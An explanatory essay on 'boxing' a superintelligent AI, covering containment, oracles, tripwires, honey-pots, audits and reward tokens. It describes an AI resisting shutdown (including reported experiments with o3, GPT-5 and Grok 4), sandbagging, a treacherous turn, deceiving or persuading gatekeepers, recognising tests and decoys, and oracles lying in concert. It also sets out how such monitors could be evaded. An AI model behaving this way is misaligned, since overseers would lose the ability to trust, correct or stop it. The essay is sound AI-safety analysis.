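# Boxing a superintelligent AI: containment, monitoring and the influence of the contained system

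## What problem is boxing meant to solve?

Boxing is a proposed safeguard for very capable artificial intelligence. The builders would keep the AI in an environment where it can do no harm, mainly by limiting its contact with the outside world. The proposal comes from a debate about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the danger such a system would pose and possible countermeasures.

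That definition specifies "virtually all domains", so it excludes a chess program that can beat every living player but is useless at everything else. In Oxford University Press' *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview about the book, Bostrom described most AI then in use as similarly specialised, such as programs that ranked search results or transcribed speech, many of which were better than people at one narrow task. Today's general-purpose models range much more widely, but a superintelligence would outdo people at nearly everything, including the planning and persuasion that people would need to keep it in check.

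### Two principal-agent problems

Bostrom analyses the danger as a principal-agent problem, a concept from economics. Such a problem can arise when one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act in the principal's interest. Danaher (2014), in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of a house-buyer who has no time to look at houses and hires an agent to view them and negotiate. Their interests diverge because the agent wants the fee and will never live in the house. The agent also knows things the buyer cannot check, such as how many houses the agent visited and how hard the agent bargained. Shareholders have the same problem with company managers, and often respond by paying them in shares.

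A project to build a superintelligence would have this problem in its familiar form. A sponsor, perhaps a government or a wealthy individual, pays scientists and programmers to do the work. The sponsor has to worry that they will serve their own ends, or that a disloyal employee will sabotage the project. Bostrom treats this as a serious but ordinary difficulty, which background checks, version control and independent auditors can reduce. These precautions slow the work, and a project in a close race may skimp on them, but people at least know which precautions to take.

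Boxing addresses what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how the makers of a superintelligence can ensure that it does what they want. Once the system is running, the project becomes the principal and the AI becomes its agent.

Controlling a superintelligent AI differs from managing a difficult employee, because the usual remedies depend on facts about human beings. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) shows this for the AI agents now on the market, which plan and carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Bonuses and fines work on people because people care about money. Robots, in a line Kolt quotes from the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Engineers could program an AI to care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to remove. Monitoring may also be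 difficult, because an AI may act too fast, and in too many places at once, for anyone to follow. People who hand over a task because the AI does it better than they can are badly placed to judge how well it was done.

Kolt points out that present agents often do harm through incompetence, as when a customer-service system misstates a company's policy. A superintelligence is, more or less by definition, competent, so the main worry is its motives. Bostrom argues that two familiar remedies are inadequate here. Laws and markets restrain an agent only while there is some balance of power, so they cannot restrain an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead so large that it could get its way against all opposition. Trial periods also provide weak evidence. Engineers normally test a technology on a small scale and infer how it will behave later, but an AI that can plan strategically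 might behave well while it is weak or watched and change course once it can succeed, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

### Why Bostrom does not assume good motives

Boxing matters because a sufficiently intelligent machine might not be benevolent. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives two reasons not to assume it would be.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and this skill can serve any ends. There are exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But these exceptions give no reason to expect a superintelligent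 AI to be benevolent.

Bostrom can accept that there are moral truths and still deny that a superintelligence must discover them and act on them. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If so, an AI could know what is right and have no inclination to do it. If Hume was wrong, the AI might still have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. Or it might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Armstrong, in *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, defends a narrower version of the thesis in steps: superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist; humans who could build a human-level AI could build it with an extremely broad range of goals; and the same holds for any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly.

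Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones engineers will build. It therefore means that we can't assume a superintelligent AI would be safe, but it doesn't show that one would be dangerous. To argue that there is a danger, Bostrom relies on a second idea, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI would stop working towards its current goal if it were switched off or its goal were rewritten, so it has a reason to resist both, even if it places no value on its own existence.

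The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which goes back to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A superintelligence manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Because more matter and energy always allow it to make more paperclips, it converts the Earth, and then growing parts of the universe, into paperclips and the means of making them. It bears people no malice, but it has reason to harm them because they are made of usable matter and might try to turn it off.

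An AI with a limited goal may still not stop once it has reached it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers several goals more modest than making as many paperclips as possible. One is "at least one million paperclips", which gives the AI a utility of 1 if at least a million exist and 0 otherwise. After making a million, a sensible reasoner would still not be completely certain that it had succeeded, since it might have miscounted or have a false memory. The AI therefore puts its probability of success at some *p* slightly below 1, and stopping has an expected utility of *p*. Making a few more paperclips raises both the probability and the expected utility to *p* + *ε*. However small *ε* is, this is better than *p* as long as the extra effort uses up nothing the AI values, so the AI keeps making paperclips.

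Changing the goal to exactly one million paperclips rules out a surplus, but the AI can still keep counting and inspecting the ones it has, and build ever more computing hardware to check its own reasoning. A target range of 999,000 to 1,001,000 fails in the same way. Bostrom also considers an AI that stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. Such an AI might build only one factory, but nothing ensures that the first adequate plan it finds is modest, and it could easily be the plan a maximiser would choose. The lesson is that people convince themselves they have found a safe goal much more easily than they find one, though Bostrom does not conclude that every goal fails.

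In the last few years, philosophers have strongly challenged instrumental convergence. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have many final goals, and that what helps with one need not help with all of them together. An AI might want paperclips and also give weight to human preferences. Many final goals would also fare very badly in a global catastrophe. Thorstad argues that, until someone says what goals an AI is likely to have and how it balances them, convergence gives little support to the claim that an AI on a catastrophic course would resist shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related point: an agent may seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently.

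Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. Tarsney represents ignorance about an AI's goals by drawing its utility function at random, asks whether such an agent would more likely than not pursue power, and answers with a qualified yes. Often, however, an agent's options can't be ranked by how much power they bring without knowing what it wants, and in those cases convergence predicts nothing. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is a large exception because that is the case Bostrom worries about.

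Experiments on whether existing models resist shutdown are suggestive at best. In one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them that they could shut themselves down by continuing to request problems. Unclear instructions probably explain much of the original result. Thorstad also notes that nothing important was at stake in the task.

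A more basic doubt is whether a superintelligence would be an agent with goals at all. Drexler (2019) observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the picture of AI as an agent borrows an abstraction that theorists first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. Tarsney agrees that very capable AI might not have to be an agent, but expects people to build agents because they can substitute for human labour. This expectation has held so far. Kolt begins with Operator, an OpenAI product released in January 2025 that ordered groceries and booked flights through a web browser. Other companies were already building their own agents.

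These criticisms seriously weaken instrumental convergence as a forecast, but weaken it less as a reason for caution. To be comfortable without any safeguard, the builders would need good reason to believe, before they switch the system on, that it has no dangerous tendency to gain power or resist correction. Orthogonality rules out the easiest reason, that such an intelligent system must also be good, and the critics do not offer another.

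### Limiting abilities or shaping goals

Bostrom divides the possible answers to the control problem into capability control, which prevents harm by limiting what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which prevents harm by shaping what it wants. Boxing is a form of capability control, as is running the AI on deliberately slow hardware. Giving the AI a final goal that includes human welfare would be motivation selection. Builders can combine many of these methods. The distinction is a little unclear, since Bostrom counts rewards and penalties as capability control. Danaher finds this confusing because a reward influences an AI only if the AI wants it.

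Bostrom insists that whatever method the builders choose must be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent. Once an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can impose limits on it, and if it has a reason to protect its goals, nobody will be able to correct those either. Engineers usually learn from early failures, but here the method has to work in the first system that reaches superintelligence.

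Some of Bostrom's readers thought he overstated the difficulty. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group, cites two of them. Brian Clegg, reviewing the book, wanted more thought about simply pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly expected people to go on reprogramming AIs whenever they disliked the results. Both assume that the AI cannot stop people from intervening. Cutting the power is also a form of capability control, and it works only if someone has made sure in advance that the AI runs nowhere else. Agar argues more broadly in *Don't worry about superintelligence* that it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the control problem, and wrong to delay the benefits of AI for fear of very improbable outcomes. He may be right, but he is still predicting that somebody will do the work, which Bostrom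 argues must be done before an AI becomes superintelligent.

A box looks very attractive to builders with a deadline, because the alternative, motivation selection, requires them to decide what a superintelligence should value, specify it without the kind of mistake made with the paperclip goals, and check that the finished system has those values. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, wrote that solving the problem in general had "proven to be considerably harder than expected", and instead examined an AI that only answers questions. Bostrom considers physical confinement easy to implement. It suits many kinds of AI, including those designed with no thought to safety, and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. It also seems to require no solution to the problem of values. If the box holds, the AI can neither fill the world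 with paperclips nor look after the people in it, and the builders have time to find out which it would do.

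## What does Bostrom mean by boxing an AI?

Bostrom first describes boxing by its result, an environment where the AI can do no harm. A later table in *Superintelligence* describes the method instead, which is to confine the AI so that it can affect the outside world only through a "restricted, pre-approved channel". An AI can be boxed in the second sense but not the first if something harmful can pass through the approved channel. The second description works better as a definition because it lets people ask whether a particular box is safe.

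Bostrom had already worked on the idea with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box*, their 2012 paper on question-answering AI. The paper reviews methods of controlling such an AI and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The box in that paper is meant to let people get answers from an AI they have no good reason to trust. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong explains that he looked for problems and methods common to many designs because nobody could predict which approach would produce a general AI.

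The book divides boxing into physical containment and informational containment.

### Physical containment

Physical containment removes the AI's means of acting on matter. The builders run the AI on isolated hardware and give it no access to robotic arms or other manipulators outside the box. Bostrom would also remove any manipulators inside the box, because the AI could use them to build a device that breaks out.

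Even a computer with no robotic arms or transmitter might affect things outside it, because electrical circuits give off some radiation as they work. An AI that could control the pattern of activity in its own processors might be able to use them as a crude radio transmitter and interfere with nearby receivers. Bostrom's remedy is a Faraday cage, a metal mesh enclosure that blocks radio signals.

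Two experiments that Bostrom describes elsewhere in the book make this a little less far-fetched than it may sound. Both used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates many circuit designs, tests them on real hardware, and keeps and varies the best. In one, researchers wanted a circuit that produced an oscillating signal, but they left out the capacitor, which had seemed indispensable. The algorithm found a circuit that turned the board into a makeshift radio receiver. It used tracks on the board as an aerial to pick up signals from personal computers in the same laboratory, then amplified them into the required oscillation. The researchers first concluded that the design should not work. The other experiment produced a circuit in which some essential components had no connection to the input or output pins. They affected the rest of the circuit through side effects, such as electromagnetic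 coupling, that engineers normally treat as a nuisance.

The experiments are weak evidence for the radio scenario in particular, because neither circuit transmitted anything to an accomplice and neither algorithm was trying to escape. They are better evidence that a wiring diagram can omit some of the ways a device interacts with its surroundings, which is the weakness Bostrom cares about most. A Faraday cage closes one gap that somebody thought of, and he asks how many similar gaps nobody has noticed. He also warns that a solid-looking box could make its builders overconfident, and that an AI with no manipulators is less useful than one with them.

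### Informational containment

Informational containment restricts what information may leave the box. The obvious first step is to keep the AI off the internet and every other network. An AI that can send messages may be able to get people to act for it, even if it can't physically act itself.

Someone still has to read what the AI produces, or there would be little point in running it. Bostrom calls these readers gatekeepers. They are the programmers while the system is in development and its owner once it is in use. The main weakness of informational containment is that the AI might persuade or trick a gatekeeper into letting it out.

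Bostrom responds by restricting how the AI can communicate. It could use a teletype, a text-only terminal, which rules out emotive sounds and images. The builders could also restrict the content, even to yes or no answers. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible messages and twenty about a million. An AI would need thousands of answers to spell out even a short computer program. Danaher accepts that an AI limited to yes and no might find it difficult to trick its way out. But the limit also restricts what the overseers can learn. They could ask whether a proposed bridge design is sound, but getting a better design would take a very long series of questions.

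*Superintelligence 13* also points to a more technical way to control what gets out, a cryptographic box proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The AI would run entirely in encrypted form, so anything it wrote to the surrounding machine would be meaningless without the key, which someone would use to decrypt the designated answer. This could prevent a leak through the surrounding software, but the person with the key would still read the answer.

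The strictest box would keep the AI in complete isolation, with no output at all, but such a system would be almost useless. Bostrom argues that even studying it to learn how a superintelligence behaves would end its isolation, because its power consumption, its use of memory and whatever remains on the hardware after shutdown all carry information to an observer. An AI that expected to be observed could shape this information accordingly. Informational containment is therefore always a matter of degree. Builders who want to learn anything from the AI can limit the information that leaves the box, but they cannot eliminate it.

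### Where boxing ends and other controls begin

Danaher describes a typical AI as having a sensor that takes in information, a processor that works on it, and an actuator that acts in response. Boxing mostly restricts the actuator. Bostrom describes three other forms of capability control. Incentive methods place the AI in surroundings where cooperating with its makers serves its own goals. Stunting limits the AI's intellectual faculties or its access to information. Tripwires are tests that automatically shut the AI down if they detect signs of danger.

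Withholding information from the AI is the clearest case of overlap between boxing and stunting. Bostrom defines informational containment by what leaves the box and discusses what goes in under stunting, although he mentions it there as something builders could do to a boxed system. Later writers have tended to include it in boxing. Danaher says that informational containment restricts the flow of information both into and out of the AI, and notes that this overlaps with stunting. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, summarise Bostrom's scheme in a table that describes boxing as "limiting sensors and actuators", which also covers inputs. The essay *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* uses "output boxing" for restrictions on what an AI can do or communicate, and notes that most discussions of boxing are about outputs.

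The two restrictions fail for different reasons, which matters more than what they are called. A limit on output can fail because of the people who read the output, while a limit on input can fail because the AI works out what its makers tried to withhold. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that has no sensors and whose memory contains only facts about peptide chemistry. The data would still reflect the state of human science and the instruments used to collect them. Those instruments would be evidence about human manufacturing and about the kind of creature that wanted to know such things. The AI could also examine its own source code and circuits, which reflect its designers' choices.

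No one knows how much a superintelligence could infer from a chemistry database, and Bostrom hedges his claim with "might" and "perhaps". Some facts may leave no trace in the data for even a superintelligence to find. But he needs only to show that builders cannot know in advance what a given body of data will reveal, and that seems right. The problem is more immediate for AI systems trained on vast amounts of human writing, since they learn a great deal about people before anyone considers boxing them.

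Tripwires overlap with boxing because some of them are part of the box. Bostrom's examples include detectors placed around a boxed AI to pick up attempted radio communication. Such a detector is a tripwire because it responds to a signal. A Faraday cage could guard against the same escape, but it counts as boxing because it blocks the signal.

Boxing also combines easily with motivation selection. Bostrom sees a natural fit with what he calls domesticity, which means giving an AI final goals that limit the scale of its ambitions and activities. The builders would try to make the AI both unable and unwilling to escape, hoping that if one safeguard failed, the other would hold.

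### Oracles

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle as an AI that acts only by answering questions. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle for arithmetic, and an internet search engine as a partial one for general knowledge. He also imagines an oracle for mathematics that could solve almost any formally stated problem that the world's mathematicians could solve together in a century. But he usually uses the word to mean a question-answering system that is superintelligent across all domains.

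Oracles suit boxes because answering questions requires little contact with the world. Bostrom compares them with genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one, and sovereigns, which pursue broad, long-term aims on their own initiative. A sovereign cannot operate from inside a box. A genie might be able to do so in a limited way, for instance by building objects only within a sealed space, perhaps behind a barrier rigged with explosives. Bostrom doubts that any such barrier would reliably hold a superintelligence that had tools and raw materials. He also sees little reason to take the risk, because people could instead ask an oracle for a blueprint, inspect it, and build the object themselves. This would be somewhat slower and less convenient, but it would let them keep the much stronger box.

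"Oracle" describes how a system acts, and "box" describes the restrictions around it. A superintelligence sealed in a vault that nobody consults is boxed without being an oracle. A question-answering system may be an oracle even if it has an open internet connection and therefore no box.

An oracle without a box could be very dangerous. If its final goal were to give the most accurate answers possible, it would have a reason to take over more computers, like the AI that keeps recounting its paperclips, and to make sure that people asked it easy questions. Bostrom therefore considers giving an oracle the more modest goals of answering truthfully and without manipulation, and otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. Its makers would load one question into its memory before starting it. The oracle would work from a stored copy of the internet, use no more than a fixed number of computational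 steps, and stop as soon as it had answered. Its makers would then reset it before loading another question.

Bostrom presents the limits on data and computation as part of the oracle's goals, which makes them a form of motivation selection. Engineers could impose much the same limits from outside by disconnecting the network and cutting the power after a fixed time, which would be capability control. The difference matters if the AI finds a way around the outside limits, because only an oracle with the right goals would decline to use it.

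*Superintelligence 15*, a later instalment of the same reading group's notes, quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, to the hope that an oracle would need no goals at all. He argues that something in an AI must be steering towards a result, because it has to decide what to think about, which evidence to gather and which of countless possible answers to give. He suggests that answering a question feels passive to us only because we do not notice the work our brains do in the background. This doesn't prove that an oracle would have ambitions beyond the question it was asked. The reading-group notes allow that an oracle might be a mere tool, with no goals in the ordinary sense, and Drexler's doubts about treating every AI as an agent apply here too. But the reply does show that "it only answers questions" describes the system's output and very little of what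 goes on inside.

It also leaves largely open what happens after the answer comes out. An oracle could give step-by-step instructions for something a genie would have done directly, or print the source code for a genie, which an incautious user might then run on an ordinary computer. Bostrom concludes that oracles, genies and sovereigns differ in which safety precautions people can apply to them, since all three ultimately make the same things possible. He says the "most prominent feature" of an oracle is that it can be boxed.

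An oracle that nobody trusts could still be useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A mathematical proof, for example, may be very hard to find, but a simple mechanical procedure can verify each step. For other questions, Bostrom suggests building several oracles with slightly different code and information, preventing them from communicating, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. Since a question can have many false answers, oracles with something to hide might not all choose the same one. He claims only that this would slightly reduce the risk. Each oracle could work out that others existed, and oracles with similar designs might well think of the same lie.

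### Confinement, containment and sandboxes

Both the idea of boxing and the word predate Bostrom's book, which gave boxing a place in a wider scheme. The older term is confinement, which comes from computer security. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to run a program on someone's private data while making sure that it cannot pass the data to anybody else. Lampson noticed that a program could leak information through means that nobody had designed for communication, such as its effect on how busy the computer was. Security engineers call these covert channels. Bostrom makes essentially the same point about reading an isolated AI's power and memory use, except that the program might now be cleverer than the people confining it.

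The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word to superhuman AI in 1993 and argued that confinement was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over several years of their own time, he argued, they could surely devise helpful advice that would also set them free. The image of a box became popular through Yudkowsky's "AI-box experiment" of 2002, a role-playing exercise in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote of a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would confine AIs to a simulated world. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy revived Lampson's term in 2012 when he wrote about the "artificial intelligence confinement problem".

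Most writers now use these words more or less interchangeably. Bloom and Multicore use two of them in the title *AI Boxing (Containment)* and define the practice as isolating a powerful AI except for limited communication with a human liaison. IAI's *The AI containment problem* uses both "containment" and "confinement" when discussing an AI in sealed hardware. According to the essay, secure long-term confinement is unlikely, but its proposed protocol could give researchers a little more time.

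Software engineers use a sandbox to run code they do not fully trust, often inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. Writers on AI safety use the same word for an isolated computer system with tightly restricted inputs and outputs. An ordinary sandbox can work unattended because its purpose is to keep a program away from other files and machines, whereas boxing a superintelligence also has to address the system's influence on the person reading its output.

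### Does boxing include monitoring?

Some writers use "boxing" more broadly still, to include monitoring. Boxing then aims to let people control the AI's use and development as well as to prevent its escape. Turchin's *Catching Treacherous Turn* compares a boxed AI to a nuclear power plant with four levels of defence: a design that is safe without intervention, active monitoring of the chain reaction, barriers against escape, and measures to limit the damage from a distance. Only the barriers correspond closely to boxing in Bostrom's sense. Turchin's main boxing methods include detecting when the AI turns against its makers, which Bostrom would class as a tripwire, and limiting its capabilities, which he would class as stunting. *Superintelligence 15* uses "oversight" to mean the degree to which people have a continuing say in what an AI does, which is similar to the human control included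 in this broad sense of boxing. The term is the reading group's own, and the group uses it to compare oracles with other kinds of AI, not as a synonym for boxing.

Bostrom's book discusses monitoring an AI and having people decide what to do with its output, but he does not include either in his account of boxing methods. A box as he defines it could work without anyone looking inside. He discusses monitoring under incentive methods, because a project that rewards good behaviour has to watch the AI to evaluate it, and again under tripwires. After an automatic shutdown, the programmers can study recordings of what happened, change the AI's code or its environment, restart it, or abandon the project. He discusses human decisions about the AI's output in connection with oracles and blueprints.

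Later writers added the broader label, which suggests that a box gives people control over an AI's use and development. Summaries that follow the book more closely, by Danaher and by Alfonseca and colleagues, keep boxing separate from tripwires. "Monitored containment" is a clearer name for the combination of the two, because people can restrict an AI's contact with the world without learning what it is doing or how they ought to change it.

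## What does monitoring add to a box, and what does it let people decide?

Monitoring lets builders look for signs of whether a boxed superintelligence is benevolent or hostile. Without it, they could keep one of each in identical boxes for years and have no more reason to release one than the other. Monitoring also gives them grounds to throw away an answer they distrust, stop the AI when it does something odd, or alter it and try again. These powers account for much of the appeal of boxing, since few people would go to the expense of building a superintelligence merely to keep it locked up.

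The powers are only as useful as the observations that guide their use. Unlike a nuclear reactor, a superintelligence might know that people were watching and change its behaviour, so every method of monitoring has to allow for that possibility.

### Tripwires

Bostrom describes three kinds of tripwire, which monitor an AI's behaviour, ability or content and shut it down automatically if triggered. Behavioural tripwires, such as devices that detect radio signals around a box, respond to what the AI does, so they can go off only once it has tried something.

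An ability tripwire can go off earlier, because it responds to what the AI could do. The builders test the AI regularly and, in Danaher's summary, shut it down if it shows a new ability, improves unusually fast at some skill, or comes close to a threshold they set in advance. A team might decide to stop if its AI became able to break into a well-defended computer network, even if it had never tried. The test shows what the AI can do only if the AI does its best. An AI that understood the rule would have a reason to do badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

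Content tripwires examine the AI's internal processing and shut it down after a suspicious change, for instance in how it represents its final goals. They might look for what Bostrom calls the conception of deception, the moment when an AI first realises that it should conceal its thoughts. Until then the AI has no reason to disguise anything, so a detector that recognised this realisation would catch the AI before it had any practice at hiding. Nobody knows whether the moment would be so distinct. An AI that learned from human writing, which contains many examples of deception, might pick up the idea gradually.

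Bostrom thinks tripwires could be useful, especially during development and alongside other methods. But he worries that an advanced AI might get around one in a way nobody anticipated, and that developers may lose patience with a system that keeps stopping their work. For example, if a tripwire has a 1% chance of going off by mistake on any given day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A team that has restarted a harmless AI three times will be inclined to make the tripwire less sensitive. That may well be the right decision, but the team will be inclined to do the same after a fourth alarm, which could be real.

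In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an ability tripwire that the AI wants to set off. The AI's final goal is to be shut down, and its builders set things up so that it can achieve this only by acquiring a dangerous ability, such as the ability to escape from its sandbox. An AI that became able to escape would then use that ability to switch itself off. This has the advantage of removing the motive for sandbagging. However, it depends on giving the AI exactly the intended goal, which is no easier than in other kinds of motivation selection. An AI that badly wanted to be shut down might also try to frighten people into doing it.

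### Test questions, honey-pots and several oracles

A tripwire responds only when something triggers it, but overseers can also actively test the system for problems. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss ways of doing this, which they call "checks and balances", in their 2012 paper on oracles. The simplest is to ask the oracle questions whose answers people already know. This takes little effort, and a false answer would be a valuable discovery. The method should expose an oracle that is incompetent or lies carelessly.

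A cleverer oracle could try to recognise the tests. This may be easier than it sounds, because people can work out the answers to the test questions but not to the questions they need a superintelligence for. An oracle that was truthful about every problem humans had solved, and false about some of the others, would pass every such test. The overseers can make the tests harder to recognise by starting with an answer and building a problem around it. For example, they could hide a flaw in the design of a large computer system and ask the oracle to list every flaw it finds. An oracle that wanted to keep a few flaws secret, perhaps to use later, would have to guess which ones the overseers had planted.

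A honey-pot is a decoy that offers the AI a chance to do something forbidden. It might be a network socket that seems to lead to the internet but triggers a shutdown. *Superintelligence 13* describes honey-pots as an addition to tripwires, meant to tempt an undesirable AI into revealing itself. Taking the bait is strong evidence against an AI, but ignoring it is much weaker evidence in its favour, because a dangerous AI may also ignore the bait if it recognises the decoy or is waiting for a better opportunity.

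Honey-pots may do more good as a deterrent than as a test. Once an AI knows that its overseers use decoys, it can't be sure that any apparent way out is real, and if half of them are fake, an escape attempt has at best an even chance of success. An AI that cares about the distant future can wait for better odds, though. Bostrom describes an extreme form of this uncertainty, which he calls anthropic capture (the name is unrelated to the company Anthropic). An AI might suspect that its entire world was a simulation and behave in whatever way it expected the simulators to reward. Its overseers would then need no decoys to keep it in order, but its behavior would depend on its guess about what the simulators wanted, which its makers do not control.

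The last of these checks is to compare several oracles. In Bostrom's version, people see an answer only if slightly different oracles agree on it without communicating. This works very well if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three oracles answers falsely 1% of the time. The chance that all three answer a given question falsely is then 0.01³, or one in a million. But if the oracles lie on the same occasions, because they have similar goals and similar reasons to lie, the chance remains 1%, the same as with one oracle. Restricting boxed oracles to yes-or-no answers also weakens the comparison, because each question then has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree. If they could answer a technical question at length, they may well choose different falsehoods.

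Bostrom's estimate that comparing oracles would slightly reduce the risk therefore seems about right. The 2012 paper makes similarly modest claims for its methods as a whole.

### What a thousand clean checks establish

Overseers who do not want to rely on artificial tests can check the oracle's ordinary work. After it has answered real questions, they choose some of the answers at random and investigate each of those thoroughly. The oracle can't know in advance which answers they will choose, so it can't be honest only in those.

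If a share *e* of all answers is false, *n* independent checks of randomly chosen answers will all come back clean with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If 1% of answers are false, the chance of a thousand clean checks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If 0.1% are false, it is about 37%. Setting (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives an *e* of about 0.003, so a thousand clean checks put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of false answers, with 95% confidence. If the true share were higher, the overseers would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding nothing wrong. The limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so halving it takes twice as many checks.

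This is a good result, and few human advisers could match it. But it applies only to the kinds of question whose answers people can check, and it describes only what the oracle did during the audit. If the oracle's circumstances or plans changed afterwards, its *e* might be very different.

The more serious limitation is that *e* measures only how often the oracle gives false answers, regardless of how much harm each one could do. An oracle that told one lie in every million answers would have a 99.9% chance of passing a thousand checks, and the one lie might concern the design of the next AI. Similarly, an auditor who samples a bank's transactions will quickly find frequent small errors but will probably miss a single enormous theft. If exactly one of an oracle's thousand answers is false, checking a hundred of them at random has a 10% chance of finding it. The overseers would have to check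 950 to have a 95% chance.

At that point people might as well check every answer, or at least every answer that something important depends on. They can feasibly check a mathematical proof, but they may not be able to check a proposed economic policy or a drug whose effects take decades to appear, and these are among the problems they would most want a superintelligence to help with.

### Reward tokens

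An AI that expects to be caught may still misbehave if it has nothing to lose. Bostrom's most precise proposal for giving it something to lose is a system of reward tokens. Before building the AI, the builders generate secret numbers, each the key to a cipher, to serve as tokens. They give the AI the final goal of receiving these numbers, which nobody else wants. They store the tokens securely, send the AI one at regular intervals while it cooperates, and arrange to destroy the rest if it tries to take them. The cryptography is meant to stop the AI from making its own rewards.

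An AI that wanted as many tokens as possible might still decide to seize the store. If it expected ten tokens from cooperating and a million from a successful theft, a 2% risk of failure would hardly deter it. Bostrom therefore makes each token worth far less than the one before. The first token gives the AI 99% of its maximum possible utility, the second gives it 99% of what is left, and so on. If the maximum is 1, the first three tokens are worth 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.000099. Each token is worth 99 times as much as all later tokens combined.

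Bostrom then supposes that the AI always believes that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, while cooperating brings the risk below 1%. Let *R* be the utility the AI has still to gain, and assume that losing a token ends the supply. The two choices compare as follows:

| The AI's choice | Chance of keeping the next token | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | at most 0.98 | at most 0.98*R*, even if success secures every later token |
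| Cooperate, with no later tokens | more than 0.99 | more than 0.99 × 0.99*R* = 0.9801*R* |
| Cooperate, with later tokens about as reliable | more than 0.99 | about 0.99*R* or more |

The AI does better by cooperating in both cases, though only slightly if the next token is also the last. Because of the steep discount, a successful theft can add at most 0.01*R* to the value of the next token, so the AI has almost nothing to gain from attempting one.

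The result depends on several assumptions. If the AI could replace a lost token by earning another later, a failed defection would only delay it, and defecting might become the better choice. The AI must also care only about tokens. After six of them, only a trillionth of its original utility remains to be gained, so even a very faint interest in something else could outweigh all the tokens still to come. Finally, the 2% and 1% are the AI's own beliefs, and its overseers have to keep the first above the second. An AI confident of deceiving them might put the risk of defecting at 0.1%, and the same calculation would then favour defection.

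Bostrom does not think the scheme would necessarily work, and Danaher reports three of his doubts. First, the AI may come to distrust the people who administer the tokens, or worry that they will make a mistake, become incapacitated or lose power to somebody else. It would then stop believing that cooperation kept its risk below 1%, and might take dangerous precautions to protect its supply of tokens. Second, people may be unable to tell whether the AI's actions are good for them, and would then reward whatever looked good. The third doubt concerns more esoteric possibilities, such as the AI being unsure whether it is living in a simulation.

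The second doubt seems to me the most damaging one for monitoring in general, because better administration can't fix it.

A project can appoint reliable people to hand out the tokens, but they still have to judge the AI's work, and the AI understands it better than they do.

### Decisions about use and decisions about shaping

Monitoring helps people decide how to use the AI, including which questions to ask, which answers to act on, and when to give it more access to the world. It also helps them decide how to shape the AI, including whether to correct a fault, retrain it, reset it to an earlier state or shut it down.

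Some decisions about using a boxed AI are much easier to reverse than others. People who don't act on an answer lose only the benefit it would have brought, and they can change their minds later, but the effects of acting on it may be permanent. Widening the AI's access is riskier still, because an AI with a network connection might copy itself to other machines, and disconnecting the original would then achieve little. This suggests starting with questions whose answers are easy to check and keeping the AI's access restricted even after a long run of good answers.

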